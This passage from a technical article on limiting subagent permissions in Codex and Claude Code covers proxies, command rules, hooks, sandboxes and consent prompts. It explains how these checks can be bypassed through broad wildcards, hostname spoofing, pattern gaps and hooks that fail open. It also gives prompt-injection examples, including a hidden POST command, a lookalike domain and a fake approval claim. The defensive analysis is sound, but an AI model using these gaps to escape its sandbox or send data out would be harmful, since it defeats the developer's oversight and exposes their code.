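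The two `enabled` lines do different jobs. The one under `permissions` gives the program network access, and the one under `features` starts the proxy that restricts it:

| Network access | Proxy | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Off | On | No network, and the proxy does nothing |
| On | Off | Direct access to any host |
| On | On | Access only to hosts that the rules allow |

Because the settings are separate, a developer can turn on the proxy everywhere and write lists of hosts in advance without giving any program network access. Similarly, administrators' network rules can start the proxy without the user's setting, but they can't turn on network access that the sandbox keeps off. The drawback is that forgetting one line is enough to cause the situation in the second row of the table.

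Other configuration files can also change these limits. Codex merges profiles that have the same name, so a second `release-notes` profile elsewhere could add hosts. If any loaded file contains the older `sandbox_mode` setting, Codex normally uses the older settings instead of the session's default profile. A host program can guard against both problems by giving each generated profile a unique name and testing the limits before the child starts. In that test, a request to `docs.example.org` should succeed, while requests to any other host and direct connections that skip the proxy should fail.

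### How Claude Code differs

Claude Code's proxy comes with its sandbox and has no separate switch. If a command tries to reach a host that isn't on the list of allowed hosts, Claude Code usually holds the connection until someone decides whether to allow it, but in `bypassPermissions` mode it allows the connection. The `strictAllowlist` setting makes the proxy refuse the connection instead.

All subagents use the parent session's sandbox settings, so if the user adds a host for one child, shell commands from every agent in the session can reach it.

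Anthropic has added a feature to auto mode that is closer to a grant. Since version 2.1.271, a shell command can carry its own list of extra hosts. If Claude Code approves the list, only that command can reach those hosts, and only while it runs. Hosts in `deniedDomains` stay blocked even if a command requests them. Claude Code rejects these lists when `strictAllowlist` is on, so a user has to choose between a fixed list and temporary additions.

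The rules for Claude Code's web-fetching tool can also undo the separation between the two children. The rule `WebFetch(domain:docs.example.org)` lets the tool read the release notes, but Claude Code also adds that host to the list of hosts that sandboxed shell commands can reach. The test child's commands use the same list, so a malicious test could send source code to the site.

Running the release notes child as a separate session with its own settings would avoid this, but the list of allowed hosts could still contain hosts from earlier work. When a user allows a host and chooses "don't ask again", Claude Code saves a `WebFetch` rule for future sessions, and `strictAllowlist` accepts hosts from such rules. The host program would have to keep the user's saved rules out of the child's session.

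### How narrow a one-host limit is

OpenAI points out that host rules don't determine whether an allowed site is trustworthy. They also can't separate one part of a site from another. Many libraries publish their release notes on GitHub, but a grant for `github.com` also covers everyone else's repositories, including an attacker's. Wildcards can be broader than they look, as with `*.github.io`, which covers the website of every GitHub user who publishes one there.

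Sites that accept uploads are a particular problem because a program can send data to them as well as read from them. Codex cloud, which runs agents on OpenAI's machines, offers a preset list of 71 domains for downloading software, including `github.com`, `google.com` and `azure.com`, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*. The list saves developers from finding the right hosts by trial and error, but it is much too broad for a child that only reads release notes.

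Redirects are less of a problem when the proxy handles them. If `docs.example.org` redirects a program to another site, the program has to make a new request, and the proxy checks that host too. A redirect can still break a legitimate download, since large sites often keep files on a different host from their pages. Allowing that one host is safer than using a wildcard. A tool that fetches pages from outside the sandbox has to check every redirect itself, because its requests don't go through the sandbox's proxy.

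The proxy can also misidentify the host. By default, Claude Code's proxy relies on the hostname the program gives it and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to use this to reach hosts that aren't on the list, and suggests that users who need stronger protection use a custom proxy that inspects traffic. Filters can have bugs as well. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the security startup AIR found a flaw in the network filter of Vercel Sandbox, a widely used product, that could let agents send data outside approved networks.

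### Limits on methods and paths

A proxy that can read web requests can also filter them by method, such as GET for reading a page or POST for submitting data. Codex cloud can restrict an agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which are mainly for reading.

In an example attack from OpenAI, a user asks Codex to fix a problem described on GitHub, and the description contains a hidden command that posts the latest code change to an outside site. A list of allowed hosts would block the request unless it included that site. The limit on HTTP methods would block it either way, because the command uses POST. The method limit wouldn't stop every leak, since a GET request can carry text in its address.

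HTTPS encrypts the method and path, so the proxy has to decrypt the connection to check them. It presents its own certificate to the program, reads the request, and opens a second encrypted connection to the site. The Codex proxy's "limited" mode allows the same three methods as Codex cloud, and it blocks HTTPS requests when decryption is off.

The Codex proxy can also apply rules to particular paths. If the release notes were on GitHub, the profile could allow `github.com` and turn on decryption with `mitm = true`, then add this:

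```toml
[[permissions.release-notes.network.mitm_hooks]]
host = "github.com"

[permissions.release-notes.network.mitm_hooks.match]
methods = ["GET"]
path_prefixes = ["/example/parser/releases"]
```

Once a host has a rule of this kind, the proxy refuses any request to that host that doesn't match one of its rules. For example, a rule could let the child read one GitHub project's releases but not open an issue or browse another repository. A limit like this could have worked for AISI's agents, which needed GitHub for downloads. The rules take some care to write, though. For instance, a rule that allows only GET would break `git clone` over HTTPS, which also uses POST.

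These features may not be stable. The proxy's documentation from April 2026 describes both, and OpenAI listed the "limited" mode among Codex's settings that month, but its July page on permission profiles mentions neither. GitHub says the firewall for its Copilot cloud agent can similarly restrict URLs as well as domains. Claude Code has an experimental setting that decrypts traffic but doesn't filter the contents.

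A proxy that decrypts traffic can read everything the program sends, including passwords, and programs that don't trust its certificate will fail. But decryption also lets the proxy handle logins. If the release notes were private, Codex's proxy could add an access token to each request after it left the sandbox. Claude Code can give a command a placeholder and replace it with the real token as it sends the request on, but only for hosts the user has chosen. In both cases the child can use the account without holding the token, much as OpenSSH's worker can get a message signed without holding the private key.

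### Reading pages without a live connection

The release notes child needs text from a website, which doesn't necessarily require a network connection of its own. There are three ways to provide the text:

| Method | What contacts the site | What the child controls | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Live connection | Any program in the child's sandbox | The whole request | Any of those programs can send data |
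| Fetch tool | The tool, for the child | Usually just the page's address | The tool has to check hosts, redirects and private addresses |
| Cached search | Nothing, at the time of the search | The search terms | The page may be missing or out of date |

By default, Codex searches a cached index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages, so the site's owner never receives the child's search terms, although OpenAI does. This avoids both granting the child access to the site's host and the risk that the child sends source code there. The user can also restrict search to certain domains or turn it off. With `--yolo`, search switches to live results unless the user sets it otherwise, so a host program that relies on the cache should set `web_search = "cached"`.

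A cached page can still contain a prompt injection, and OpenAI advises treating all search results as untrusted. The cache is least useful right after a library releases a new version, because the index may not include the notes yet. The child could try the cache first and report which versions it found. If version 5 is missing, the parent can request a new child with a fetch tool limited to `docs.example.org`. A live connection makes sense only if the job needs a program that a fetch tool can't replace, such as a package manager.

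The child that runs the tests can also work offline, even if version 5 of the library isn't installed yet. Codex cloud runs a setup script with internet access before the agent starts, then removes any secrets the script needed and, by default, turns off the network. If the setup script installs the library, the child doesn't need a connection to run the tests.

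## Limiting which programs the child can run

The grant for the test child lists one command, `make test`, but that command lets the child run a lot of code that the grant doesn't list. This makes the grant less narrow than the release notes child's, which allows a single host.

### What `make test` can start

`make` reads a file in the project called `Makefile`, finds the lines under `test`, and normally passes them to a shell. In a Python project, those lines might start the test runner pytest, which reads its own settings file, loads plugins and then imports the test files. The test files import the project's code, which imports the library. Any of this code can start other programs, and only the first step appears in the command.

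Anyone who can change one of these files can therefore change what `make test` does. For the library upgrade, that includes the maintainers of version 5, because the tests will run their new code.

Even commands that sound read-only can run a project's code. Git runs scripts called hooks at set points, and Anthropic warns that running git in a new directory can execute that directory's hooks. Claude Code normally runs `cd` and read-only git commands without asking, but in `default` mode it asks for permission before running a single command line that changes to a different directory and then runs git there.

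The manual for sudoers, the file that lists which commands users may run through sudo, describes a partial remedy. In one example, an operator may run a backup script with extra rights but can also write to the folder that contains it. The rule therefore includes a digest, a short fingerprint of the script's contents, and sudo refuses to run the script if they have changed. A digest of the `Makefile` wouldn't cover the test files. A grant could instead name a Git commit, which fixes the contents of every file that Git tracks, but not of libraries that the developer installed separately.

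### Five forms of command limit

| Form | Example | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed command | `make test` and nothing else | Whatever the project's files make it do |
| Prefix rule | Any command that starts with `make test` | Every later argument |
| Pattern | `git log *` | Any text in place of the `*` |
| Validating script | A script that searches the command for forbidden words | Whatever its author didn't think of |
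| Purpose-built tool | `run_tests`, which takes no arguments | Whatever the program behind it does |

The prefix `make test` is too broad for the test child. `make` accepts several targets at once, so `make test deploy` would match the prefix and also run the project's deployment steps. A fixed command avoids this, but then the child can't rerun a single failing test. If it needs to, the grant can list a second fixed command.

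Patterns are harder to judge by eye. In a Claude Code rule, `*` matches any text, including spaces. The rule `Bash(git * main)` seems to allow git operations on the main branch, but the `*` also matches options before the subcommand, including one that makes git run another program. Anthropic recommends putting the `*` after the subcommand, and Claude Code warns at startup about allow rules that put it earlier.

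The sudo manual describes a similar problem with a rule meant to let operators read log files whose names start with `messages`. Sudo compares the arguments as a single string, so the wildcard can also match a space and the name of a second, secret file. The manual suggests using a regular expression that doesn't allow spaces.

A rule for a program that runs other programs is even broader. According to Anthropic, `Bash(devbox run *)` allows whatever command comes after `run`. When Claude Code matches a rule, it ignores a few simple wrappers, such as `timeout`, but not `npx`, `docker exec` and similar tools. A safe rule has to name both the runner and the command it runs.

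### Codex's prefix rules

OpenAI's *Rules* describes a command limit that compares separate arguments instead of one string. A rule for the tests could look like this:

```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["make", "test"],
    decision = "prompt",
    match = ["make test", "make test deploy"],
    not_match = ["make -k test"],
)
```

Codex checks the arguments by position. The first must be `make` and the second `test`, so `make -k test` doesn't match. A position can also hold a list of alternatives. The `match` and `not_match` lines are examples that Codex checks when it loads the rule, and here they show the problem with `deploy`.

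A rule can allow a command, make Codex ask first, or forbid it. If several rules match, Codex applies the strictest decision. A developer who forbids `make` and allows `make test` has therefore forbidden both. (Claude Code works the same way, with deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules.)

Agents often combine commands in a short shell script. If the script consists of plain words joined by operators such as `&&`, Codex splits it and checks each command. An allow rule for `make test` wouldn't allow `make test && git push`, because no rule allows `git push`. If the script has variables, wildcards or redirections, Codex treats the whole script as a single command that starts with `bash`, so the rule for `make test` doesn't match `make test > log.txt`.

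OpenAI calls this conservative, which is true for allow rules. It works less well for rules that forbid commands, because a forbidden command inside a more complicated script may not match its rule. In Codex's default mode, a command that matches no rule still runs in the sandbox without network access, so the sandbox limits the damage when the text check misses a forbidden command.

The "allow" decision makes Codex run the command outside the sandbox without asking. OpenAI (2026) gives two rules that its own engineers use, one for viewing and listing proposed changes on GitHub with `gh`, and the other for inspecting a Kubernetes cluster with `kubectl`. Both programs need the network and come from outside the project, so running them outside the sandbox is reasonable. But the second rule covers every `kubectl get` command, including one that prints the cluster's secrets if the developer's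 account can read them.

Allowing `make test` in this way would be a mistake, because version 5's code would run with all the developer's rights. The rule would also apply too widely, since Codex's children share their parent's rules by default. Codex loads rule files at startup, so they suit standing policy better than a grant for one child. Codex may suggest a prefix when it asks for approval, and a developer who accepted `make` alone would allow every target in the project.

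For the test child, it is better to have no allow rule and run `make test` inside the sandbox.

### Claude Code's database reader

Anthropic gives an example of a validating script for a child called `db-reader`, which should only read from a database. The child's only tool is Bash. Before each shell command runs, Claude Code passes it to the script through a `PreToolUse` hook. The script searches the command for the words INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE, DROP, CREATE, ALTER and TRUNCATE, ignoring case. If it finds one, it exits with code 2. Claude Code then blocks the command, and the child gets a message that only SELECT queries are allowed.

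Anthropic says a hook that exits with code 2 stops the call before Claude Code checks its permission rules, so an allow rule elsewhere can't let the command through. The hook runs only while this child is active, so it doesn't restrict the parent.

What the script decides to block is less reliable:

| What the child tries | Filter's result | Correct? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An ordinary `UPDATE` statement | Blocked | Yes |
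| A `SELECT` for rows marked "delete" | Blocked | No, it only reads |
| A `SELECT` that calls a stored function that writes | Passes | No |
| A query file that contains an `UPDATE` | Passes, unless the command itself has one of the words | No |
| `echo hello > notes.txt` | Passes | No, it writes a file |

The last row is the most serious. The script never checks that the command is a database query, so it allows any shell command that doesn't contain one of seven blocked words. Claude Code's other rules may still block some commands or prompt the user for approval, but the filter alone doesn't make the child read-only.

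The filter can also fail while the child keeps its shell. Anthropic warns that on macOS and Linux the hook blocks nothing if the script file isn't executable. If the user hasn't trusted the folder that the role file came from, Claude Code starts the child but skips the hook. It also ignores hooks in roles from plugins, so a plugin that included `db-reader` would supply the shell without the filter. The script uses the program `jq` to extract the command. If `jq` isn't installed, the script searches an empty string, finds nothing and lets the command pass.

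A read-only database account gives a much better guarantee, because the database refuses writes however the child words them, unless they go through a stored procedure that runs with its owner's rights. The filter can then provide a clear error message. An MCP server could also replace Bash with a single tool that runs queries through the read-only account.

The test child needs only one command, so its hook can refuse everything else:

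```bash
#!/bin/bash
COMMAND=$(jq -r '.tool_input.command') || exit 2
if [ "$COMMAND" != "make test" ]; then
  echo "This child can only run: make test" >&2
  exit 2
fi
```

Whoever writes this script doesn't have to predict every harmful command, and the script blocks everything if `jq` is missing. It still depends on Claude Code running the hook, so the host program should test it with a harmless command that the script forbids before giving the child its task.

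A role file's list of denied tools can't replace a hook that blocks particular commands. Anthropic notes that an entry such as `Bash(git push *)` in a child's `disallowedTools` removes the whole Bash tool. This errs on the safe side, but a developer who wanted a test child that couldn't push code would get one that couldn't run the tests either. A deny rule in the settings blocks only the matching commands, but it also applies to the main conversation and every other child.

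### What sudo's command lists can't do

Administrators have used command lists in sudo for decades. The sudo manual gives the example of a rule that allows every command except shells and `su`, which switches to another user. A user can get around this rule by running a copy of a forbidden program under a different name, so the manual calls such restrictions "advisory at best". Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude Code's deny and ask rules for shell commands. These rules match the form of a command that Claude usually writes, so the same program called in another form can get past them.

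A list of allowed commands is stronger, but a permitted program can start others. Many editors, for example, can open a shell. Sudo 1.9.8 added an option called `intercept`, which checks the programs that a permitted command starts against the same list. Sudo (2021), a post on the project's blog, describes two practical problems with it. With shells blocked, listing files from inside the editor `vi` failed, because `vi` runs other commands through a shell. `vipw`, which edits the list of user accounts, failed as soon as `intercept` was on, before any commands had been forbidden.

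`make` normally uses a shell too, so a rule against shells would stop `make test` at its first line. The developer could instead list every program the tests start, but that list might be long and would change with the tests.

Even a complete list wouldn't control what the programs do. According to Arch Linux's copy of the manual, `intercept` can't check commands built into the shell or stop a shell from reading and writing sensitive files. A program may also be able to change the command during the short delay between the check and the start of the new program. Since version 1.9.12, one of sudo's two interception methods checks again after the delay. Another option, `noexec`, stops a program from starting any others. This suits a program that only displays text, but `make` would be useless under it.

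For editors, the manual recommends `sudoedit`, which avoids giving the editor extra rights. A user who may change one system file gets a temporary copy of it. The editor runs with the user's ordinary rights, and sudo then updates the real file from the copy. If the user opens a shell from the editor, the shell has no extra rights either. The tool has only one operation, replacing the contents of a named file. A user who can write to the file's folder might replace the file with a link to another one, so by default sudo refuses to edit files in folders the user can write to.

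A test suite can't work quite like this, because it has to run code. The host program can still limit which files and network hosts that code can reach, whatever programs the code starts.

### A sandbox that covers every descendant

A sandbox can limit the programs a child runs because the processes that a command starts inherit its limits. Wiesen describes the weaker methods OpenAI tried first in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. An early version set environment variables that sent network traffic to a dead address, and put fake `ssh` and `scp` programs where the system would find them before the real ones. This stopped many ordinary tools, but a program that opened its own connection could ignore these measures.

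Windows Firewall can block a program by name, but a rule for `python.exe` would cut off all the developer's Python programs, not just the ones Codex had started. Codex now creates two Windows users for its commands, one offline and one online, and the firewall blocks all outbound traffic from the offline user. The developer can therefore keep a test suite off the network without knowing which programs it starts.

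The test child should also have a command rule. The rule limits which commands the model can request, so a malicious instruction in the test output can't make the child run a different one. It also gives the developer something short to approve.

Without a sandbox, limiting which commands an agent can run can do little to restrict it if it can also write files. Claude Code has a setting for commands that should run outside its sandbox, and Anthropic warns about using it for interpreters, project scripts, or tools that act on project files. Claude could write a file and then run it with the user's full access. The same would be true of `make test` if the agent could edit the `Makefile`. Inside a sandbox, editing the `Makefile` wouldn't help the child escape, because the new commands would have the same limits.

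Some of Claude Code's defaults can undo the pairing. If a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, and Anthropic notes that an allow rule for the command also approves the retry. An allow rule for `make test` could let the tests run with full access after the sandbox had blocked something they tried. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default.

Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` prevents commands from being retried outside the sandbox, and setting `failIfUnavailable` to `true` makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start. An allow rule is usually unnecessary because auto-allow mode runs most sandboxed commands without asking.

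### The grant for the test child

With these limits, the test child's record becomes more specific:

| Field | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Operation | `run_tests`, with no arguments |
| Command behind it | Exactly `make test` |
| Code | A copy of one named commit, with version 5 installed |
| Files the tests can read | The copy and basic system files |
| Files the tests can write | `/tmp/upgrade-tests`, which contains the copy |
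| Network | None |
| Environment | Set by the host program, without passwords or tokens |
| Processes | Whatever `make test` starts, all in one sandbox |
| Time limit | 30 minutes |

The child has no shell. Its `run_tests` tool could be a small MCP server. In Claude Code, local MCP servers run outside the sandbox, so the server has to put the tests in one itself. On Linux, it could go to the copy's folder and use Codex's sandbox command:

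```shell
codex sandbox linux --permissions-profile upgrade-tests make test
```

The `upgrade-tests` profile no longer needs its rule for reading the original project, because the tests now run in the copy. The profile also keeps the tests from reading files elsewhere in the developer's home folder. If the tests could read those files, they couldn't send them out directly without a network connection, but they could print them in the log, which the child reads. If the project's version of Python is in the home folder, the profile also needs a rule that lets the tests read it.

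The host program has to make the copy, since the parent can't write files. Claude Code can give a child a temporary Git worktree, which is a second working folder for the same repository, but a worktree is a poor substitute for a copy. Anthropic says it starts from the default branch unless the user changes the setting, so it may not contain the developer's latest commits. It also lacks files that Git doesn't track, which often include installed libraries. When a session works in a worktree, Claude Code's sandbox allows writes to most of the main repository's `.git` folder, so a malicious test could damage the project's history.

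A separate copy avoids this, and the host program should delete it after the run. Otherwise the tests could leave behind an altered `Makefile` or Git hook, which would run with the developer's full rights if the developer later used the copy.

The time limit has to apply to the tests as well as the model. Claude Code's `maxTurns` setting counts the model's turns, so it wouldn't stop a test that hangs. After 30 minutes, the host program should stop `make` and every process `make` started, including any still running in the background.

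These limits protect the developer's machine, but they don't guarantee accurate test results. Version 5's code runs in the same process as many of the tests, so a malicious release could make a failing test appear to pass.

Some test suites won't run under this grant. For example, a suite that starts a database in Docker needs access to Docker's socket, which would defeat the sandbox. The child should report which tests it couldn't run, so the developer can run them in a separate virtual machine.

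## Asking the user for consent

The host program has to ask the developer, who issues the grant, before it starts the release notes child. The developer can only make an informed decision if the prompt shows what they would be allowing, and many current prompts don't. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in production agents show a raw single-line command, which gives the user less information than a plan or a preview of file changes would.

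*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. Users had let the agent act without prompts in 80 of these, and the prompt was uninformative in 31. A few reports had both problems. One prompt was for `python3 setup.py`, which, like `make test`, reveals little about what the command will do.

### A poor prompt and a good one

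A poor prompt for the release notes child might look like this:

```
The agent needs internet access to finish checking the upgrade.

[Yes]   [Yes, and don't ask again]   [No]
```

"The agent" could be the parent or either child, and "internet access" could mean one site or all of them. The reason given is the goal of the whole task rather than of this child's part. It is also unclear which future prompts the second button would turn off.

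A better prompt would be longer:

```
Start a subagent that can contact one website?

Subagent      notes-7f3a, role "release notes reader"
              (from your own agents folder)
Requested by  The main agent, while working on your message:
              "Would upgrading to version 5 break the build?"
Purpose       "List the breaking changes between versions 4 and 5"
              (written by the main agent)
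Can contact   docs.example.org, HTTPS only
Can't         Read your files, run commands or start subagents
Ends          When it reports, or after 10 minutes
Main agent    Gets no new permissions, but reads the report

[Start]   [Don't start]   [Read the full task]
```

Each line gives the developer a chance to notice a particular mistake:

| Line | Where the host program gets it | What the developer might notice |
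| --- | --- | --- |
| Subagent | The new child's identifier and its role file | A downloaded role with a familiar name |
| Requested by | The parent's identity and the developer's own message | A child that has nothing to do with the request |
| Purpose | The parent's request | A job that doesn't need a website |
| Can contact, Can't | The permissions it has computed for the child | An unexpected host, or network access combined with source code |
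| Ends | The expiry in the grant record | A permission that outlasts the job |

The "Can't" line matters because the grant record lists only what the parent lacks. If this child also inherited permission to read the repository, the record would still show one harmless-looking host. The prompt should therefore show everything the child will be able to do (the set E from the formula), not just the grant.

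The last button is there because the child could send the task message to the website. If the parent has pasted source code into the message, the developer can only find out by reading it.

### Why the model shouldn't write the prompt

The parent's model may have read something malicious before it asks. Suppose a comment in the repository claims that the release notes have moved to `docs-example.org`, a site that an attacker owns. The model might believe this and describe its request as "read the official release notes". If the consent prompt contains only that description, the developer can't spot the problem. If the host program fills in the prompt from the grant record instead, the developer will see `docs-example.org`, the host the child would contact. The developer could still miss the hyphen, so the host program could also mark any host that the developer has never approved before.

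When *AC4A* (2026), an access control system for agents, denies an action, ordinary code works out which permission is missing and displays it to the user. Users can also describe a permission in their own words, such as letting the agent see their calendar for July. A model turns the description into a formal permission, which the user can check and edit before the system adds it.

The purpose is the only line the parent model has to write, because the host program can't determine why the child is needed. The host program can put the purpose in quotation marks, label it as written by the parent, and limit its length. Without these safeguards, the parent could include a line break and a fake "Ends" line in the purpose.

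The host program must also grant exactly what the developer saw. It can draft the grant record before it asks, fill in the prompt from the draft, and save that same record if the developer agrees. If the parent changes the request while the prompt is open, the host program has to ask again. *Janus* (2026), which keeps signed logs of what agents do, similarly ties each approval to the exact proposal under review.

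The proposal can still be false. In tests where a model handled loan requests, *Janus* refused every loan that the model declared to be over the limit, but it paid seven others because the model had understated the amount requested. *Janus* doesn't check the model's declaration against its source, and the purpose line in a grant prompt has the same weakness.

A prompt also has to fit on the screen. According to Anthropic, Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything that answer would allow. Since October 2026, users also can't approve a recently blocked call unless they can read it in full, even if it is cut off only because the terminal window is too short. If a grant's list of hosts is too long to display, the grant is probably too broad.

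### How a child's request reaches the user

When a parent asks to start a child, the host program can ask the developer directly, and only the parent is waiting for an answer. Requests from a child that is already running are harder for the developer to follow. For example, the release notes child might find that version 5's notes link to a second site, and its request could appear while the developer is discussing something else with the parent.

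In Codex, each agent has its own thread, or conversation. OpenAI documents that an approval request can appear from a thread the user isn't looking at. The prompt shows the source thread's label, and the user can press `o` to open that thread before answering. This is a good design because the user may understand a request better from a few lines of the child's thread than from a summary.

A consent prompt should include the subagent's role, so that the user knows what kind of agent is making the request. Codex lets developers give subagents display nicknames, and OpenAI's examples are "Atlas", "Delta" and "Echo". These nicknames help users tell three reviewers apart, but a user who sees a request from "Atlas" can't tell from the name whether Atlas reads web pages or edits files.

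Claude Code shows a background child's permission prompts in the main session. Anthropic notes that pressing Esc denies that one tool call without stopping the child, so if the user refuses a child writing release notes access to a second site, it can keep using the first. On most prompts the user can add a comment to their answer, such as "the notes on the first site are complete".

A child can't start that exchange itself. Even if the role file lists the tool for asking the user questions, Claude Code removes it from every subagent except forks, which copy the parent's tools. If the release notes child doesn't know which of two sites is official, it has to request permission to visit one, or report back so the parent can ask the user.

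Names become less useful when children start their own subagents. Claude Code displays nested subagents as a tree below the input box, and the user can open a row to see the path back to the main conversation. A consent prompt could include that path. A request from `lookup-2` is hard to judge by name alone, but adding "which the test child started" would alert the developer that a child meant to work offline is now requesting access to a website.

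If nobody is there to answer a prompt, the action fails in Codex and the parent gets the error. In November 2026, Claude Code added a setting, `permissions.denyInsteadOfPrompting`, that denies any call that would wait for a prompt and lets the agent continue. It also applies to subagents. This is useful for overnight jobs, which one unanswered prompt could otherwise delay until morning.

The error should distinguish "nobody answered" from "the user refused". After a refusal, the parent should drop the idea, but if nobody answered, it can list the request in its final report for the developer to consider later. A request may also never reach the user. Until a change in October 2026, Claude Code's cloud sessions cancelled forms from MCP servers without showing them.

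A subagent's report can't count as the user's approval, and neither can a message between agents. A web page might contain the sentence "the user has approved full access", and the subagent might repeat it in its report. Claude Code delivers such a report under a header stating that any approval claims in it are the subagent's words and carry no authority from the user. If the report mentions permission settings such as `bypassPermissions`, Claude Code also adds a warning line. The parent's model could still treat the claim as true, but its next tool call has to pass the usual permission checks.

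### One approval or many

Suppose the release notes child has to read forty pages. The host program could ask the developer once, when the child starts, or before every page:

| | Once, at the start | Before each page |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | 1 | 40 |
| What the developer sees | The whole job and its limits | The exact address of each page |
| What might get through | A harmful request within the limits | A harmful request among many routine ones |
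| What the protection relies on | Software that enforces the limits | A developer who reads every prompt |

Asking before each page could catch an address that contains part of the task, but only if the developer is still reading by then.

Some evidence suggests that people consider larger decisions more carefully. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of permission prompts. Users evidently read plans, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to security, and a typical command is probably less open to objection than a typical plan.

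*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about what makes them step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, at 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% stepped in because an agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. A consent prompt that describes a subagent's whole job lets developers judge something they already watch for, which is whether the agent is doing the right thing.

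Approving a subagent once is safe only if software enforces the limits afterwards. Otherwise, the user is trusting it with whatever it does next. Sandboxes work similarly, in that the user accepts a boundary and the agent stops asking about actions inside it. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%.

For the test child, repeated prompts would add nothing at all. Its `run_tests` tool takes no arguments, so the second prompt would be identical to the first. A child that posts comments on GitHub is different, because a list of hosts can't tell a sensible comment from an embarrassing one, and other people may read it before anyone can delete it. There the host program should show the developer each comment before the child posts it. And if any child needs something outside its grant, such as a second host, that calls for a new question however recently the developer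 answered the first one. (How long an approval should last is a separate matter.)

Prompts for each action also achieve little if the agent can act another way without asking. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action that a permission covered, and they found no way to approve actions in advance. But its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings and did things without asking that needed approval in chat mode, such as opening Gmail. Michael and Roesner conclude that frequent prompts can make users appear to be in control while their actual control shrinks.

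### How closely people read prompts

Many users ignored permission requests before coding agents existed. In 2012, Android phones listed an app's permissions just before installation, and the user could accept them all or cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) surveyed 308 users online and observed 25 more in a laboratory. In both groups, only 17% paid attention to the permissions while installing an app. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed.

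Coding agents ask far more often, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the resulting inattention "approval fatigue". Users approved roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to an earlier Anthropic figure reported by InfoQ (2026). By August 2026, Anthropic put the share at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too.

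A better test is to show people something they ought to refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and told them only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it didn't run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

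The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the study to explain why it was making an automatic reviewer the default. But even if real users were three times as attentive, they would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands. The decline over a session also means that a well-written prompt for a child may get little attention if it is the sixtieth of the afternoon, so the host program has to limit prompts across the whole session, not just for each child.

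Developers who review code carefully don't seem to be much more careful about approving agent actions. Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type this way, compared with 67% of everyone else, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers were most likely to do this for access to the internet, outside services and connected tools (36%), and least likely for reading secrets and other sensitive files (21%). The release notes child's request is of the type that gets the least scrutiny.

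Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to be enough to make people review actions closely, either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

The survey relies on developers' own accounts of their habits, its sample wasn't meant to represent all developers, and "often approved at least one type" is an easy threshold to meet. It also can't show how many harmful actions got through. Encouragingly, developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in a file, less often approved four of the riskier types of action without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. The same reasoning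 supports listing a child's hosts and limits, although the survey can't establish that the diffs caused the extra care.

Clear wording doesn't always stop users from approving actions that overreach. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond what the task required. Participants who reviewed every action individually allowed 40% of those seven.

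Their answers did depend on the action, so they were reading at least some of the time. In that group, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, 35% let it read private messages, and 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling. But they seem to have judged whether an action sounded reasonable rather than whether the task called for it. A developer could easily approve a documentation site unrelated to the upgrade because it sounds harmless. This is a reason to put the developer's own message next to the child's purpose, where a mismatch is easier to see.

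Fewer prompts don't guarantee better answers either. Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance and saw about 11 prompts instead of 18. They approved 67% of the unnecessary actions they were asked about. The comparison is rough, because their own rules determined which actions they saw, but it doesn't support the idea that people automatically use the time they save to read more carefully.

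### Consent through an ordinary act

Some operating systems avoid asking a security question by treating something the user was going to do anyway as permission. On a Mac, a sandboxed app may have no access to the user's documents. When the user chooses "Open", a separate trusted program displays the file dialog, and the app can't see or control what is in it. Once the user picks a file, the system gives the app access to that one file. Designers of secure systems call the trusted program a powerbox.

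*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner et al., 2012) extended the idea beyond files. In its design, an app that wants to take photos includes a camera button supplied by the operating system. The system checks that the button is properly visible and that the click came from the user before giving the app access to the camera. The app can't get access by drawing its own button or simulating a click.

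This solves several of the problems with prompts. The user doesn't face a tiring stream of questions, the permission covers exactly what the user chose, and the app's description of its own purpose doesn't affect the decision.

Getting consent through a form or button works well for an agent when the user already knows what the agent will need. The developer could start the upgrade task from a form and enter `docs.example.org` in its websites field. The host program would save that choice as a grant for one release notes child, without giving it to the parent. The developer could also authorise one test child by clicking the host program's "Run tests" button.

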